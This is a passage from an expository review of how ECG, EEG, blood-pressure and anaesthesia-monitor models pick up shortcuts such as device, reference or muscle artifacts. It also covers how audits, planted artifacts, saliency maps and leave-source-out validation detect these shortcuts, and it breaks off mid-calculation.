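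To isolate the contribution of the index, a trial has to give both groups an early alarm. *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index*, a protocol published by Mulder, Florax and colleagues in February 2026, describes such a trial. It randomly assigns 142 patients to an alarm when the index exceeds 85 or an alarm when the MAP drops below 72. Part of the monitor is covered so that anaesthetists can't tell which alarm they are hearing, and they decide for themselves whether to treat. The main outcome is the depth and duration of hypotension. The trial has a non-inferiority design, so it tests whether the MAP alarm is at most slightly worse than the index. If the MAP alarm meets that standard, hospitals would have little reason to pay for the index as an alarm, however high its AUROC.

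### Weak heart pumping from the ECG

The same check applies to networks that detect a weakly pumping heart from an ECG. Doctors measure pumping strength with ultrasound, as the share of blood that the left lower chamber ejects with each beat. ECG machines don't print this share, but they do print the heart rate, the width of the QRS complex and other standard measurements, some of which are associated with a weak heart. For example, the QRS complex is often wide in these patients because the electrical signal spreads slowly through damaged or enlarged muscle. A network could therefore be relying on these measurements rather than finding something invisible to doctors.

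A suitable baseline is a logistic regression or random forest that uses only these printed measurements, age and sex. Researchers train it on the same patients as the network and test it on the same new patients. The network may not perform much better than this baseline. In research on hypotension, Mukkamala and colleagues found one study in which deep learning clearly outperformed logistic regression. The other comparisons they reviewed showed no major difference, and the simpler methods did better in two of them.

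A near tie would mean something different here than it does for the index. A wide QRS complex is a real sign of heart disease, and a model that relies on it will probably still work to some extent at another hospital. But a network that mainly measures QRS width will miss weak hearts in patients with a narrow QRS complex, and this won't show in its overall AUROC if most of the weak hearts in the test data have a wide one. Researchers can check for this by calculating the AUROC separately for patients whose printed measurements are all normal. If the network still ranks those patients well, it is using information that the measurements don't contain.

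The baseline can also contain a shortcut. The ECG machine's software calculates the printed measurements, and different manufacturers use different methods. If one hospital's machines report slightly wider QRS complexes and that hospital also treats more heart failure, the simple model's accuracy will come partly from the difference between machines and not only from the disease. Recalculating all the measurements with one program reduces this risk.

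### Blood pressure without a cuff

Some wristbands estimate blood pressure from the PPG, and researchers hope to do the same with the pulse sensors that hospitals already clip to patients' fingers. Michard and colleagues report that the models used for this need regular calibration with an ordinary arm cuff. Several wristbands are approved for medical use, but studies validating them have produced conflicting results. Poor circulation in the hand, which is common in patients in shock, probably makes the estimates less reliable however good the model is.

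Calibration creates an obvious baseline, which is to repeat the last cuff reading until the next one. This uses no PPG at all, yet it can look surprisingly accurate. Suppose people's usual systolic pressure, the peak in each beat, varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg. Each person's readings vary around their own usual level with a standard deviation of 5. If a device simply repeats the calibration reading, its error is the difference between two readings from the same person. The average error is zero and the standard deviation is

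√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 mmHg.

Michard and colleagues give the usual international limits for blood pressure monitors as an average error below 5 mmHg and a standard deviation below 8. The device would meet both. Across people, its estimates would also correlate with the true readings at

15² / (15² + 5²) = 0.90,

because people with high pressure at calibration mostly still have high pressure later. A plot of estimated against true pressure would look excellent, although the device had measured nothing since the calibration.

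Developers should therefore report the model's error next to the error from using the calibration cuff reading as every prediction. They should also test whether the model tracks changes in blood pressure since calibration, which the repeated reading can't do because it always predicts a change of zero. This test needs participants with real rises and falls in blood pressure.

Michard and colleagues cite a study that meets part of this requirement. During the start of anaesthesia, changes in blood pressure estimated from a finger sensor correlated strongly with changes measured by an arterial catheter. Simply repeating a cuff reading could not have produced this correlation. However, blood pressure usually falls when anaesthesia begins, and the drugs also change the pulse wave in other ways. A model could therefore do fairly well by recognising that the patient is anaesthetised and predicting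 a typical fall. The right baseline would be the average fall at each minute after the drugs are given, and patients whose pressure rises or stays the same would provide a harder test.

Blood pressure models described as needing no calibration require other baselines. One is the average pressure for a person's age and sex. Arteries stiffen with age, which changes the shape of the pulse, so a model could infer age from the pulse and predict the average pressure for that age. These models also need a subject-wise split, in which no person appears in both the training and test data. Otherwise, a model can identify a person from the signal and repeat the cuff readings it was trained on.

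## Testing whether the model relies on the shortcut

Even if an origin classifier can identify the device from the signal, and the device correlates with the diagnosis, the diagnostic model may not be using that cue. The checks described so far can suggest that the model relies on it but can't confirm this. To confirm it, researchers have to change only the cue, or only its link with the label, and check whether the model's predictions change.

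### Why two common measurements are not enough

Developers often point to one of two other measurements, decodability or the model's score on data from sources outside its training. They measure decodability by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict where the data came from using the model's internal representation. Mussabayeva and colleagues compared the two measurements across several networks and found that high decodability was associated with poor scores on outside data in one dataset and good scores in another.

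One network was trained to fill in hidden stretches of the signal. On EEG from three brain–computer interface experiments, a probe identified which experiment a recording came from 80% of the time, and the AUROC across experiments was only 0.63. With the same training method on ECGs from PTB-XL, the probe identified the recording site 37% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from always naming the largest site. Yet this network had the worst AUROC on other sites of all the ECG networks compared, at 0.71. Another ECG network, MERL, reached 0.87, even though the probe identified the site 60% of the time.

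The signal-filling network also did poorly on the sources it was trained on, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.72. So its low scores on outside data probably came from representations poorly suited to the task, not from a shortcut. Neither measurement could show whether the network relied on a shortcut, because neither changes the cue.

### The four steps of PhysioTRACE

In September 2026, Mussabayeva's team published a procedure for testing reliance directly, called PhysioTRACE. It applies to foundation models, which are large networks trained on many recordings so that others can reuse them. Such a network, the encoder, turns each recording into a list of numbers. Researchers leave the encoder unchanged and train a small classifier, the head, to make a diagnosis from those numbers. The audit has four steps:

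1. Recover: measure how well a probe can predict provenance from the encoder's output.
2. Stress: reverse the link between provenance and label in the test data, and measure how far the head's AUROC falls.
3. Intervene: remove the part of the encoder's output that carries the provenance, and repeat the stress test.
4. Verify: check that the removal helps more than removing random parts, and that it costs little accuracy.

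The first step gives a number of bits per recording. For each test recording, it compares the probability that the probe assigns to the true provenance with the share of recordings that have this provenance, and then averages over the recordings:

information = average of log₂ [P(true provenance | encoder output) / share of that provenance].

If three EEG references are equally common and the probe always gives the right one a probability of 90%, the result is log₂(0.9 / 0.333) ≈ 1.43 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58. A result of zero means the probe does no better than predicting from how common each reference is. This step does not determine the verdict.

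For the stress test, the researchers train two heads on the same encoder output. The exposed head learns from data in which the cue goes with the label. The control head learns from the same data, reweighted so that cue and label are unrelated. The researchers then test both heads on the same new recordings with the link as it was in training, with no link, and with the link reversed. They do not alter any recording. They only change how much each one counts:

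weight = wanted share of this label and device / actual share of this label and device.

The earlier example of 1,000 people and two devices shows how this works. The link reverses if the four groups count as follows:

| Group | Recordings | Should count as | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, device A | 400 | 150 | 0.375 |
| Ill, device A | 100 | 350 | 3.5 |
| Healthy, device B | 150 | 400 | 2.67 |
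| Ill, device B | 350 | 100 | 0.29 |

The weighted data still have 550 healthy and 450 ill people, with 500 on each device, so nothing changes except the link. Mussabayeva and colleagues then calculate the excess vulnerability, G, which is the exposed head's loss of AUROC minus the control head's loss:

G = (exposed, as in training − exposed, reversed) − (control, as in training − control, reversed).

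If the exposed head simply labels everyone on device B "ill", its AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.25, as in the earlier table. Suppose the control head ignores the device and scores 0.80 both times. Then G = (0.75 − 0.25) − (0.80 − 0.80) = 0.50.

Reversing the link can also make the test harder. The healthy people on device B came through a cardiology ward, so their hearts may look less healthy than those of people at a check-up clinic. Giving them 2.67 times the weight would then lower the score of any head, including one that ignores the device. The researchers subtract the control head's loss in score to remove this effect.

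Reweighting reduces precision because a few recordings get large weights. In this example, the 1,000 weighted recordings give about as much precision as 420 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also needs recordings in every group. In the Chagas data, no weighting could reverse the link between source and label for SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL, because each source has only one label.

In the third step, the researchers treat each recording's numbers as a point in a space with many dimensions and look for the directions in which provenance shifts the points. They then flatten the space along those directions. For a single direction u of length 1, and a point h measured from the average of the training data after rescaling, the new point is

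h − (u · h)u.

Both heads stay unchanged. If the exposed head relied on this part of the encoder's output, G should now be close to zero.

Removing the chosen directions could also remove signs of disease, so a drop in G is not enough to justify it. In the fourth step, the removal is approved only if it reduces G more than removing any of a set of random directions does, and if the loss of ordinary accuracy stays within a limit set beforehand. The audit has three possible results: the model does not rely on the shortcut, it does and the removal is approved, or it does and the removal is refused.

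### Changing the reference of an EEG

Mussabayeva and colleagues first tried the audit on a shortcut they had created. They took EEGs labelled normal or abnormal and calculated three versions of each, with voltages measured against the average of all electrodes, the electrode at the top of the head, or the ears. The brain activity and the diagnosis are the same in all three.

The exposed head was trained on data in which one reference was more common in abnormal EEGs. According to the training settings, 60% of the abnormal examples and about 7% of the normal ones used that reference. The table gives the results on 185 new recordings for one of the two kinds of encoder, averaged over five training runs. The last column is the share of recordings whose diagnosis changed when the reference changed.

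| Head | AUROC, link as in training | AUROC, no link | AUROC, link reversed | Diagnoses that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 13.8% |
| Exposed | 0.836 | 0.732 | 0.611 | 44.5% |
| Exposed, reference directions removed | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 15.3% |

The exposed head's score fell by about 0.22 and the control head's did not fall, so G was 0.225. With the other kind of encoder, G was 0.197, and changing the reference changed 38.5% of the exposed head's diagnoses and 9.8% of the control head's. On an ordinary test, with the link as it was in training, the exposed head scored 0.06 higher than the control, so a developer choosing by test score would have picked the wrong head.

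For example, in one of the five runs, the exposed head gave a normal recording a 76% probability of being abnormal when it was measured against the average of all electrodes, but 14% and 19% with the other two references. The control head gave 36%, 34% and 32%. After the removal, the exposed head gave 42%, 34% and 32%, so it classified all three versions as normal.

Removing two directions brought G to within 0.003 of zero in every run, while removing random directions hardly changed it. A new probe then identified the reference only 36% of the time, down from 92%, compared with 33% for guessing. The AUROC of ordinary heads trained on a single reference changed by less than 0.002, so the two directions had contributed almost nothing to the diagnosis.

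The researchers kept each recording on one side of the split but could not confirm that they had kept all of each patient's recordings on the same side. If the model recognised patients, that might have raised the AUROCs in the table. It is unlikely to explain G, because both heads used data from the same patients and only one of them depended on the reference. A more important limitation is that a shortcut created by changing the reference is unusually clean, since the reference has nothing to do with who the patient is.

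### Three verdicts on ECG devices

Real devices record different groups of people. At one PTB-XL site, 82% of the ECGs from one of the two most common machines were normal, compared with 29% from the other. Mussabayeva and colleagues used 8,888 ECGs from these two machines to audit two encoders. ECGFounder uses all 12 leads and was trained on more than 10 million ECGs, while CLEF-Small uses a single lead. They also audited ECGFounder on two machines at another site, where device and diagnosis were almost unrelated.

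| | ECGFounder | ECGFounder, weakly linked devices | CLEF-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.023 | 0.00007 | 0.060 |
| G after removing one direction | 0.002 | Not tried | 0.022 |
| Loss of ordinary AUROC | 0.004 | Not tried | 0.039 |
| Largest loss allowed | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Verdict | Reliance, remedy approved | No reliance | Reliance, remedy refused |

The removal cut ECGFounder's G by 91%. The weakly linked pair is a useful check on the method because reweighting did not produce a high G when the training data contained almost no link to exploit.

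For CLEF-Small, removing the direction that distinguished the devices cut G by 63%, more than removing any of 100 random directions did. But it also lowered AUROC by 0.039, almost four times the limit. Afterwards the exposed head scored 0.805 with the original link and 0.847 with the link reversed, so the removal had overcorrected. The removed direction also contained information about disease.

The two encoders also show that decodability can be a misleading measure of reliance. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe distinguished the two devices with an AUROC of 0.96 from ECGFounder's output and 0.90 from CLEF-Small's. Yet the head trained on CLEF-Small's output relied on the device more than twice as much as the head trained on ECGFounder's.

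"Device" here covers more than hardware, because the two machines also differed in when the hospital used them, in the clinical workflow and in the patients they recorded. Reversing the link between machine and diagnosis therefore also changes how diagnosis correlates with age and recording year. Mussabayeva and colleagues trained a head on age, sex and recording year, without the ECG, and its G was 0.061, which is higher than ECGFounder's 0.023 and about the same as CLEF-Small's. So ECGFounder's G does not show that its head recognises the hardware.

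To narrow this down, they repeated the test on ECGs from 1990 to 1999, when both machines were in use. ECGFounder's G fell to 0.014, only 0.004 above the G of the head without an ECG. CLEF-Small's G was 0.050, which is 0.040 above that baseline. This is fairly good evidence that CLEF-Small relies on something beyond age, sex and year, though that could be a difference in workflow or illness rather than a mark of the machine.

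The researchers also tested the 3,147 ECGs that a person had checked. G was 0.002 for ECGFounder and 0.006 for CLEF-Small on these ECGs, both below 0.01, which they had set as the smallest meaningful effect. One group in this test had as few as seven ECGs, so the result can't overturn the main one, but it suggests that 0.023 and 0.060 may not be fixed properties of the two encoders.

The audit can test only for recorded provenance, so a head that shows no reliance on the device may still rely on an unrecorded filter setting. It removes only linear directions, so a nonlinear trace can survive. It also tests a head that the auditor has trained, whereas a hospital usually buys a finished model. The hospital can still reweight its own test data and measure how far the finished model's AUROC falls, but without a control head it can't tell how much of the fall comes from harder cases.

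### Planted artifacts

A simpler test, open to anyone who can run the finished model, is to add an artifact to a recording and see whether the diagnosis changes. In November 2026, Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza used this test in *Mixed Signals* on networks in which they had planted a shortcut. They also wanted to know whether a language model could find and repair the fault.

They trained a network with about 940,000 weights to recognise five diagnostic classes in PTB-XL ECGs, one of them myocardial infarction (heart attack). In each version of the training data, they put one artifact on 98% of the ECGs with a heart attack and 2% of the others. The artifact was mains hum, a calibration pulse at the start of the recording, or a "muscle filter" that removes detail above about 20 Hz. In the test data, the artifact appeared on a random half of the ECGs, as if another hospital used the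 setting regardless of diagnosis.

The networks relied heavily on the shortcut. Changing only the artifact flipped 75 to 91% of their heart attack decisions, and their AUROC for heart attacks on the test data was only 0.67 to 0.69.

Varam and colleagues then gave each failing network to three language models: the commercial model Claude Opus 5.5 and two models with public weights, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In the prompt, the researchers told the models that the network performed worse at a second hospital, especially for heart attacks, and that it should not rely on anything that doesn't come from the heart, but they did not name the cause. The models received practice ECGs from the second hospital, 500 of them with diagnoses, and could run the network 30 times and inspect its internal activity. They could edit the network's weights but not retrain it by gradient descent, the usual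 method of adjusting weights in many small steps.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3 named all three artifacts, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash missed the filter. The diagnoses could be quite exact. Claude Opus 5.5 described the filter as leaving the signal intact up to 21 Hz, halving it at 25 Hz and removing everything above 29 Hz. The true values were 20, 25 and 30 Hz. All three models then edited the weights to switch the shortcut off:

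| Planted artifact | Heart attack decisions flipped before editing | After Claude Opus 5.5 | After GLM-5.3 | After DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mains hum | 81% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Calibration pulse | 91% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Muscle filter | 75% | 2% | 3% | 14% |

The AUROC for heart attacks rose to between 0.83 and 0.86, except after DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's edit of the filter network, when it reached 0.79. A control network had no planted artifact and did worse on the test data because the patients there were more severely ill. None of the language models invented an artifact to explain this, which is encouraging because the prompt could easily have led them to do so. Only Claude Opus 5.5's explanation was fully correct.

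The best edit in each case fell 0.007 to 0.029 short of the best ordinary fix, such as further training on ECGs with the artifact added at random. But a developer must know which artifact is responsible before applying such a fix, and the language models identified it themselves. Their main contribution was therefore the diagnosis, which a developer could follow with ordinary training to make the repair.

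It is hard to say how well this would work on a naturally occurring shortcut. Varam and colleagues ran each language model only once per case, so they do not know how often each one would succeed over repeated runs. Another language model graded the diagnoses. PTB-XL is public, so the language models had probably seen material about it in training.

The planted link was also far stronger than most real ones. Its odds ratio, the odds of a heart attack with the artifact divided by the odds without it, was (0.98 × 0.98) / (0.02 × 0.02), or about 2,400. For the two PTB-XL machines in the audit by Mussabayeva and colleagues, the odds ratio was 11 to 12. The researchers who planted the artifact also kept only the networks in which the shortcut did clear damage. A weak cue mixed with real differences between patients would be much harder to identify.

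The language models found the faults in the ECG networks only because they could run the networks on real and artificial signals. In a separate experiment, they were given only the weights of an EEG network, and none of them could tell what it had been trained to do.

Planting an artifact can also test the audit itself, without a language model. Researchers who claim that their audit found no shortcut can plant one of known strength and check that the audit detects it. If the audit misses a planted hum with an odds ratio of 10, its failure to find a natural cue of that strength is weak evidence that no such cue exists.

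### An anaesthesia monitor and muscle activity

The bispectral index (BIS) is a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from EEG recorded on the forehead. Anaesthetists use it to judge how deeply unconscious a patient is. People who are awake usually score above 90, and the target for general anaesthesia is below 60.

The electrodes also record activity from the muscles of the face and scalp. This activity overlaps in frequency with the EEG, especially at the fast end, and more of it raises the monitor's index. Muscle activity is informative in most people because anaesthesia relaxes the muscles as well as slowing the brain. But many surgical patients also receive a muscle relaxant, which paralyses them and has little or no direct effect on the brain. If the monitor relies on muscle activity, a paralysed patient who is awake could appear unconscious.

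The direct way to test this is to paralyse people who are awake. Messner and colleagues did so in 2003 with three members of their own team, and *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2*, an article from an anaesthesia newsletter, gives the results. The index fell from 96 or 97 to lows between 9 and 64, although all three were fully conscious. The researchers used an early version of the monitor and did not keep the EEG, so nobody could check afterwards whether the brain signal had changed too.

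A team in Cairns, Australia, repeated the experiment in 2015 with ten volunteers and two newer versions of the monitor. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1* explains that the volunteers were anaesthesia staff. Each received two relaxants in turn, suxamethonium and rocuronium. A tight cuff kept the drugs out of one arm so they could still signal with that hand. The median index fell to 66 after suxamethonium and 73 after rocuronium. The lowest readings on the two monitors were 44 and 47, and some volunteers stayed below 60 for several minutes. The index returned to normal only once the volunteers could move again.

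This time the researchers also recorded a full EEG. They reported that it changed only by losing the traces of muscle activity and eye movements. The drugs had therefore changed the cue without changing the state of consciousness, as a test of reliance requires. The median readings suggested sedation rather than full anaesthesia, but a reading of 44 in someone who is wide awake is a serious error.

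The team later used an electronic playback system to play the same EEGs into two competing monitors, so no one had to be paralysed again. Ten of the 19 recordings of paralysis were made with suxamethonium and nine with rocuronium. Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2023), in *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, found that the Entropy monitor's main index fell below 60 in 17 of the 19. They played each EEG 30 times, and the monitor sometimes gave different results for the same EEG, mainly because of a repeating cycle inside the monitor.

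Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2025), in *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block*, did the same with the Conox monitor. Its index of consciousness fell below 60 in 15 of the 19 recordings, and 42% of its values during paralysis were below 60. These results are good evidence that the problem isn't limited to one manufacturer. They are weaker evidence of how common it is among patients, because all 19 recordings came from the same ten people.

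The 2015 study drew a letter from Short, Campbell and Leslie (2016), in *Response of bispectral index to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, and the researchers answered their critics in *Reply from the authors* (Newell, Barry and colleagues, 2016). *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* makes three objections to the conclusion that the monitor depends on muscle activity:

- In 2023 a researcher reconstructed the BIS algorithm, which the manufacturer has never fully published. The reconstruction does not appear to use muscle activity deliberately.
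- At least six clinical trials found that BIS monitoring reduced the number of patients who were aware during surgery, and these trials allowed muscle relaxants.
- In patients who were already under anaesthesia, with an index between 40 and 50, giving a relaxant hardly changed the index.

A monitor can rely on muscle activity even if its designers didn't intend it to, so the first objection, which concerns their intent, doesn't rule this out. If the algorithm measures fast activity at the forehead, and much of that activity in awake people comes from muscle, the index will fall when the muscle signal disappears. The researcher who reconstructed the algorithm also accepts that muscle relaxants may lower the index.

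The trials show that the monitor can be useful, but they don't test its reading in a patient who is paralysed and awake. Awareness during surgery is uncommon, so a monitor could prevent many cases and still miss others. Two of the trials also compared BIS with an alarm based on anaesthetic gas concentration rather than with ordinary care.

The finding in anaesthetised patients is compatible with the volunteer studies, because anaesthesia had already reduced the muscle signal and left little for the relaxant to remove. A test in deeply anaesthetised patients would therefore miss the model's reliance on muscle signal, even if that reliance is strong in people who are awake. Researchers testing other models likewise need to change the cue in the kind of patient for whom a wrong answer would matter.

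How often the problem harms patients is unknown. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* proposes a trial that compares surgery with and without monitoring in patients who are deeply paralysed throughout. The paper argues that such paralysis is now routine and that awareness does not seem to have become more common, but it describes this argument as anecdotal.

### What heat maps can and cannot show

Many papers on ECG models include heat maps, also called saliency maps, which colour each part of the trace by its estimated importance to the model's output. A typical method, integrated gradients, starts from a flat line and changes it gradually into the real ECG. At each step, it measures how sensitive the output is to each point of the trace. The score of point i is

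score(i) = (value in the ECG − value in the flat line) × average sensitivity along the way.

The scores of all the points on the trace add up to the difference between the model's output for the real ECG and its output for the flat line. They do not show whether the same pattern would predict the diagnosis at another hospital.

Such maps can give some reassurance. In *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*, Bender, Beinecke and colleagues (2022) applied several methods to a published network trained on more than two million Brazilian ECGs. They averaged the maps over 200 ECGs with atrial fibrillation and 200 normal ones. In the normal ECGs, P waves counted strongly against atrial fibrillation, as a cardiologist would expect. The pattern was similar in Chinese and German data.

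The maps can also show a problem in a single recording. In several ECGs where the network missed the disease, the highest scores were on noise or a drifting baseline. In one ECG with atrial fibrillation, the highest scores were around an artifact in one lead, and the network gave atrial fibrillation a probability of only 0.8%. In another ECG, the highest scores were also on an artifact, but the network was still right.

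Bender and colleagues report that the methods disagreed. Some gave the highest scores to the tall spikes of the QRS complex, while one gave them to the areas between the spikes and to artifacts. When a spike had a high score in atrial fibrillation, the researchers could not tell whether the network was responding to its shape or to the irregular gaps between spikes. They conclude that a map of these scores cannot uniquely identify the feature that a network has learned.

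To find out whether a highlighted region really matters, researchers can remove it. Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, trained a network to predict a person's sex from an average heartbeat, which cardiologists can hardly do. The maps pointed to the QRS complex, especially the downward slope of its main spike. The researchers then blanked out one wave at a time:

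| Part of the heartbeat removed | Accuracy for sex |
|---|---|
| None | 88.8% |
| P wave | 87.5% |
| T wave | 79.8% |
| QRS complex | 62.4% |

The blanking confirms that the QRS complex matters most and shows that the T wave contributes more than the maps suggested. However, a heartbeat without a QRS complex is unlike anything in the training data, so part of the drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar signal. Replacing the wave with one from another person would be a fairer test.

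Confirming which part of the signal a network uses does not show how the network uses it. Hicks and colleagues measured the width of the QRS complex and the height and timing of its main waves, then used these measurements in a logistic regression to predict sex. The regression was 73% accurate, compared with 89% for the network. The network was therefore using something more, which the maps had not identified.

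Jones, Deligianni and Dalton (2022), in *Improving ECG Classification Interpretability using Saliency Maps*, note that examining saliency maps one ECG at a time can miss a bias shared by a whole class. They divided each heartbeat into tenth-of-a-second segments and calculated each segment's typical saliency score for every diagnosis. This could expose a cue with a fixed position, such as a calibration pulse. They had also padded short heartbeats with zeros to standardize their length, so the number of zeros partly reveals the heart rate. High scores on the zeros would suggest that the network used this information.

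A heat map is least useful for cues that have no position. Mains hum runs through the whole recording, and a filter acts on every point. A muscle filter changes the trace most where it is steepest, in the QRS complex. A network that relied on the filter could therefore produce a map centred on the QRS complex, which a cardiologist might take as a sign that the network had learned real cardiology. Researchers could detect this reliance by applying the filter to a random half of the test ECGs and counting how many diagnoses change.

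## Validating on other hospitals, devices and populations

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a cue by changing that cue, but only if they already suspect it. Data from a new hospital can differ in many ways at once, including in cues nobody has suspected, so external validation can expose a shortcut that researchers didn't know to test for. Because so many things differ, researchers can't tell from a lower score alone which difference caused it.

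### Designing the test

The held-out source should differ from the training data in the ways that matter for the model's use. For example, a model intended for other hospitals should be tested at other hospitals, and a smartwatch model on recordings from other watches. At least one source should also lack the associations that researchers found when they tabulated the label against provenance. In the earlier example with two devices, testing at a hospital that records everyone on device B would show whether the model had learned the rule "ill if recorded on device B".

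The number of ill people in a test usually limits how precisely it can measure a model's performance. For a model with an AUROC of 0.85, tested on nine healthy people for each ill one, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.11 with 20 ill people, ±0.05 with 100 and ±0.02 with 400. The same limits apply within each subgroup. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) describes a test on 4,092 patients at three sites, 357 of whom had a weakly pumping heart. That is enough for a precise overall estimate, but estimates for individual sites are less precise because each site has an average of only about 120 cases.

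Researchers should set the decision threshold before they see the new data. Suppose a different ECG machine raises all of the model's outputs by 0.1. The ranking stays the same, so the AUROC does too, but many healthy people now cross the threshold. If the researchers choose a new threshold using the new data, they will miss this failure.

The label also needs the same definition everywhere. The vision transformer study counts a heart as weak if the left lower chamber ejects 40% of its blood or less. *Importance of external validation and subgroup analysis of artificial intelligence* (Yagi, Goto and colleagues, 2022) counts only values below 40%. Doctors often round this measurement to the nearest five, so many patients may have a recorded value of exactly 40%, which is weak under the first definition but not the second.

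Researchers should report results for each site, device and patient subgroup, because a pooled score can hide a failure at one site or be too high overall. If one outside hospital has a much higher proportion of ill patients than another, a model that recognises the hospital can rank patients better across the pooled group without ranking them any better within either hospital.

### Leaving out whole sources

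Developers who have data from several hospitals can imitate external validation before anyone outside tests the model. In leave-source-out validation, they train on all the sources except one, test on that one, and repeat until each source has been the test set. In ordinary cross-validation, they split all the recordings at random, so every source appears in both the training and test data.

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, measured how well each method predicts performance at a new source. They combined 103,438 ECGs from five sources, three in China, one in the United States and one mostly in Germany, and trained models to recognise 16 diagnoses and normal sinus rhythm. They set one source aside completely, used the other four to estimate performance by each method, then trained a final model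 on all four and tested it on the fifth. The error is the estimate minus the AUROC on the fifth source, so a positive error means the estimate was too high. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the errors over the five possible test sources, with every diagnosis counting equally:

| Model | Ordinary cross-validation: average error | Standard deviation | Leave-source-out: average error | Standard deviation |
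|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | 0.113 | −0.006 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | 0.026 | −0.030 | 0.034 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | 0.041 | +0.001 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | +0.068 | 0.033 | +0.004 | 0.026 |

Ordinary cross-validation overestimated the performance of all four models. Leave-source-out estimates were nearly right on average but usually varied more. When Leinonen and colleagues combined bias and variability into a single measure of error, leave-source-out validation had the lower error for every model.

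Pooling data from several hospitals doesn't stop performance estimates from being too optimistic, because the mix of diagnoses differs so much between sources. About 85% of the mostly German ECGs are labelled "sinus rhythm", compared with 19% of those from the largest Chinese source. Atrial flutter, a fast and regular rhythm disorder, appears in 18% of ECGs from that Chinese source and 0.3% of the mostly German ones. A model that recognises the source can therefore make a good first guess at the diagnosis. This improves its results in ordinary cross-validation, where the test recordings come from the same sources, but doesn't help at a new hospital.

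Leinonen and colleagues also tested whether a network could identify which source an ECG came from. It was right for 96.9% of the ECGs when given the signal, age and sex, and for 62.5% when given only the diagnoses. Always choosing the largest source would be right for 42.4%. So the sources differ in much more than their diagnoses. Some of the difference may be trivial, since the researchers padded short recordings with zeros to a common length of about 16 seconds, and the original lengths differed between sources.

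The claim that leave-source-out validation has almost no bias is based on five test sources. For the residual network, the errors varied so widely that a true bias of 0.1 in either direction would not be surprising. There is also reason to expect the method to be slightly pessimistic, because each training round used three sources while the final model learned from four. The effect matters most when a developer has only two or three sources, because leaving one out removes much of the variety in the training data.

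Developers with data from only one source do not have this option. When Leinonen and colleagues trained on one source and tested on the others, ordinary cross-validation overestimated performance on average in 19 of 20 combinations of model and training source, by up to 0.13. Ordinary cross-validation remains the right method for hospitals that pool their data to build a model for their own use, because their future patients will come from the same sources.

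### An unexplained gap between four hospitals

A drop at a new hospital is easy to mistake for proof of a shortcut. The study by Yagi and colleagues is a useful warning. A published network for detecting weak hearts from the ECG had done well on its developers' own patients but unexpectedly worse in an external validation. To investigate, Yagi and colleagues took 221,846 ECGs from three American hospitals and one in Japan, all recorded within 14 days of an ultrasound scan of the heart. They trained a separate network at each hospital with the same design and tested it on new patients from all four. They reported these AUROCs for two of the networks:

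| Tested at | Trained at Brigham and Women's | Trained at Keio |
|---|---|---|
| Brigham and Women's Hospital, Boston | 0.913 | 0.856 |
| Massachusetts General Hospital, Boston | 0.905 | 0.849 |
| University of California San Francisco | 0.910 | 0.877 |
| Keio University Hospital, Tokyo | 0.915 | 0.914 |

The two networks looked equally good on patients from their own hospitals. Elsewhere, the Keio network lost 0.04 to 0.07, while the Brigham network lost almost nothing. At thresholds that detected 80% of the weak hearts at Massachusetts General, 41% of the Brigham network's alarms were correct, compared with 27% of the Keio network's, so the Keio network would raise nearly twice as many false alarms for each patient it found.

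American patients can't simply be harder to diagnose, because the table shows that the Brigham network did as well on them as on the Japanese patients. The cause must involve what the Keio network learned and how well that applies to the American recordings.

Yagi and colleagues found that patient mix seemed to explain little of the gap. The Brigham network did about equally well across age, sex and race. It did worse in patients with atrial fibrillation (0.856), a pacemaker rhythm (0.859) or left bundle branch block (0.791), a fault in the heart's electrical conduction that widens the QRS complex. But all four networks had similar weaknesses, so these don't explain why one network did better than another at other hospitals. The researchers could not identify the cause, but they suspected differences in how manufacturers process the signal, such as noise reduction. They could not test this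 because no hospital in the study had machines from several manufacturers.

Even if they are right, the Keio network may not have learned a shortcut. If one manufacturer's machines recorded everybody at Keio, the network could not have used the manufacturer to tell ill patients from healthy ones. It could still do badly on American ECGs because their waveforms differed from those in its training data. The Keio data were also smaller, with 30,836 ECGs against Brigham's 75,033, and may have contained fewer of the heart diseases common in the United States. Researchers could isolate the effect of size by retraining the Brigham network on a random 30,836 of its ECGs.

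### Separating the causes of a drop

Several changes can lower a score without any shortcut, and each calls for a different check:

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| Case mix or severity | Calculate the score within groups of similar patients, then reweight the groups to match the original hospital |
| Prevalence | See whether the AUROC holds up while the share of correct alarms falls |
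| Different labels | Have the same experts relabel a sample from both hospitals without knowing the source |
| Poor signal quality | Grade the recordings without looking at the model's output, and compare the clean ones |
| Too little or too narrow training data | Test a model trained elsewhere on the same new patients |
| Shortcut | Change only the suspected cue, or only its link with the label |

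For example, suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.90 at its original hospital and 0.80 at a new one. At the original hospital, 75% of the ill patients have severe disease. The model ranks a severe case above a healthy person 95% of the time and a mild case 75% of the time. The overall AUROC is the average of these figures, weighted by the share of each group:

0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.90.

At the new hospital only 40% of the ill patients have severe disease, and the two figures are 90.5% and 72.5%:

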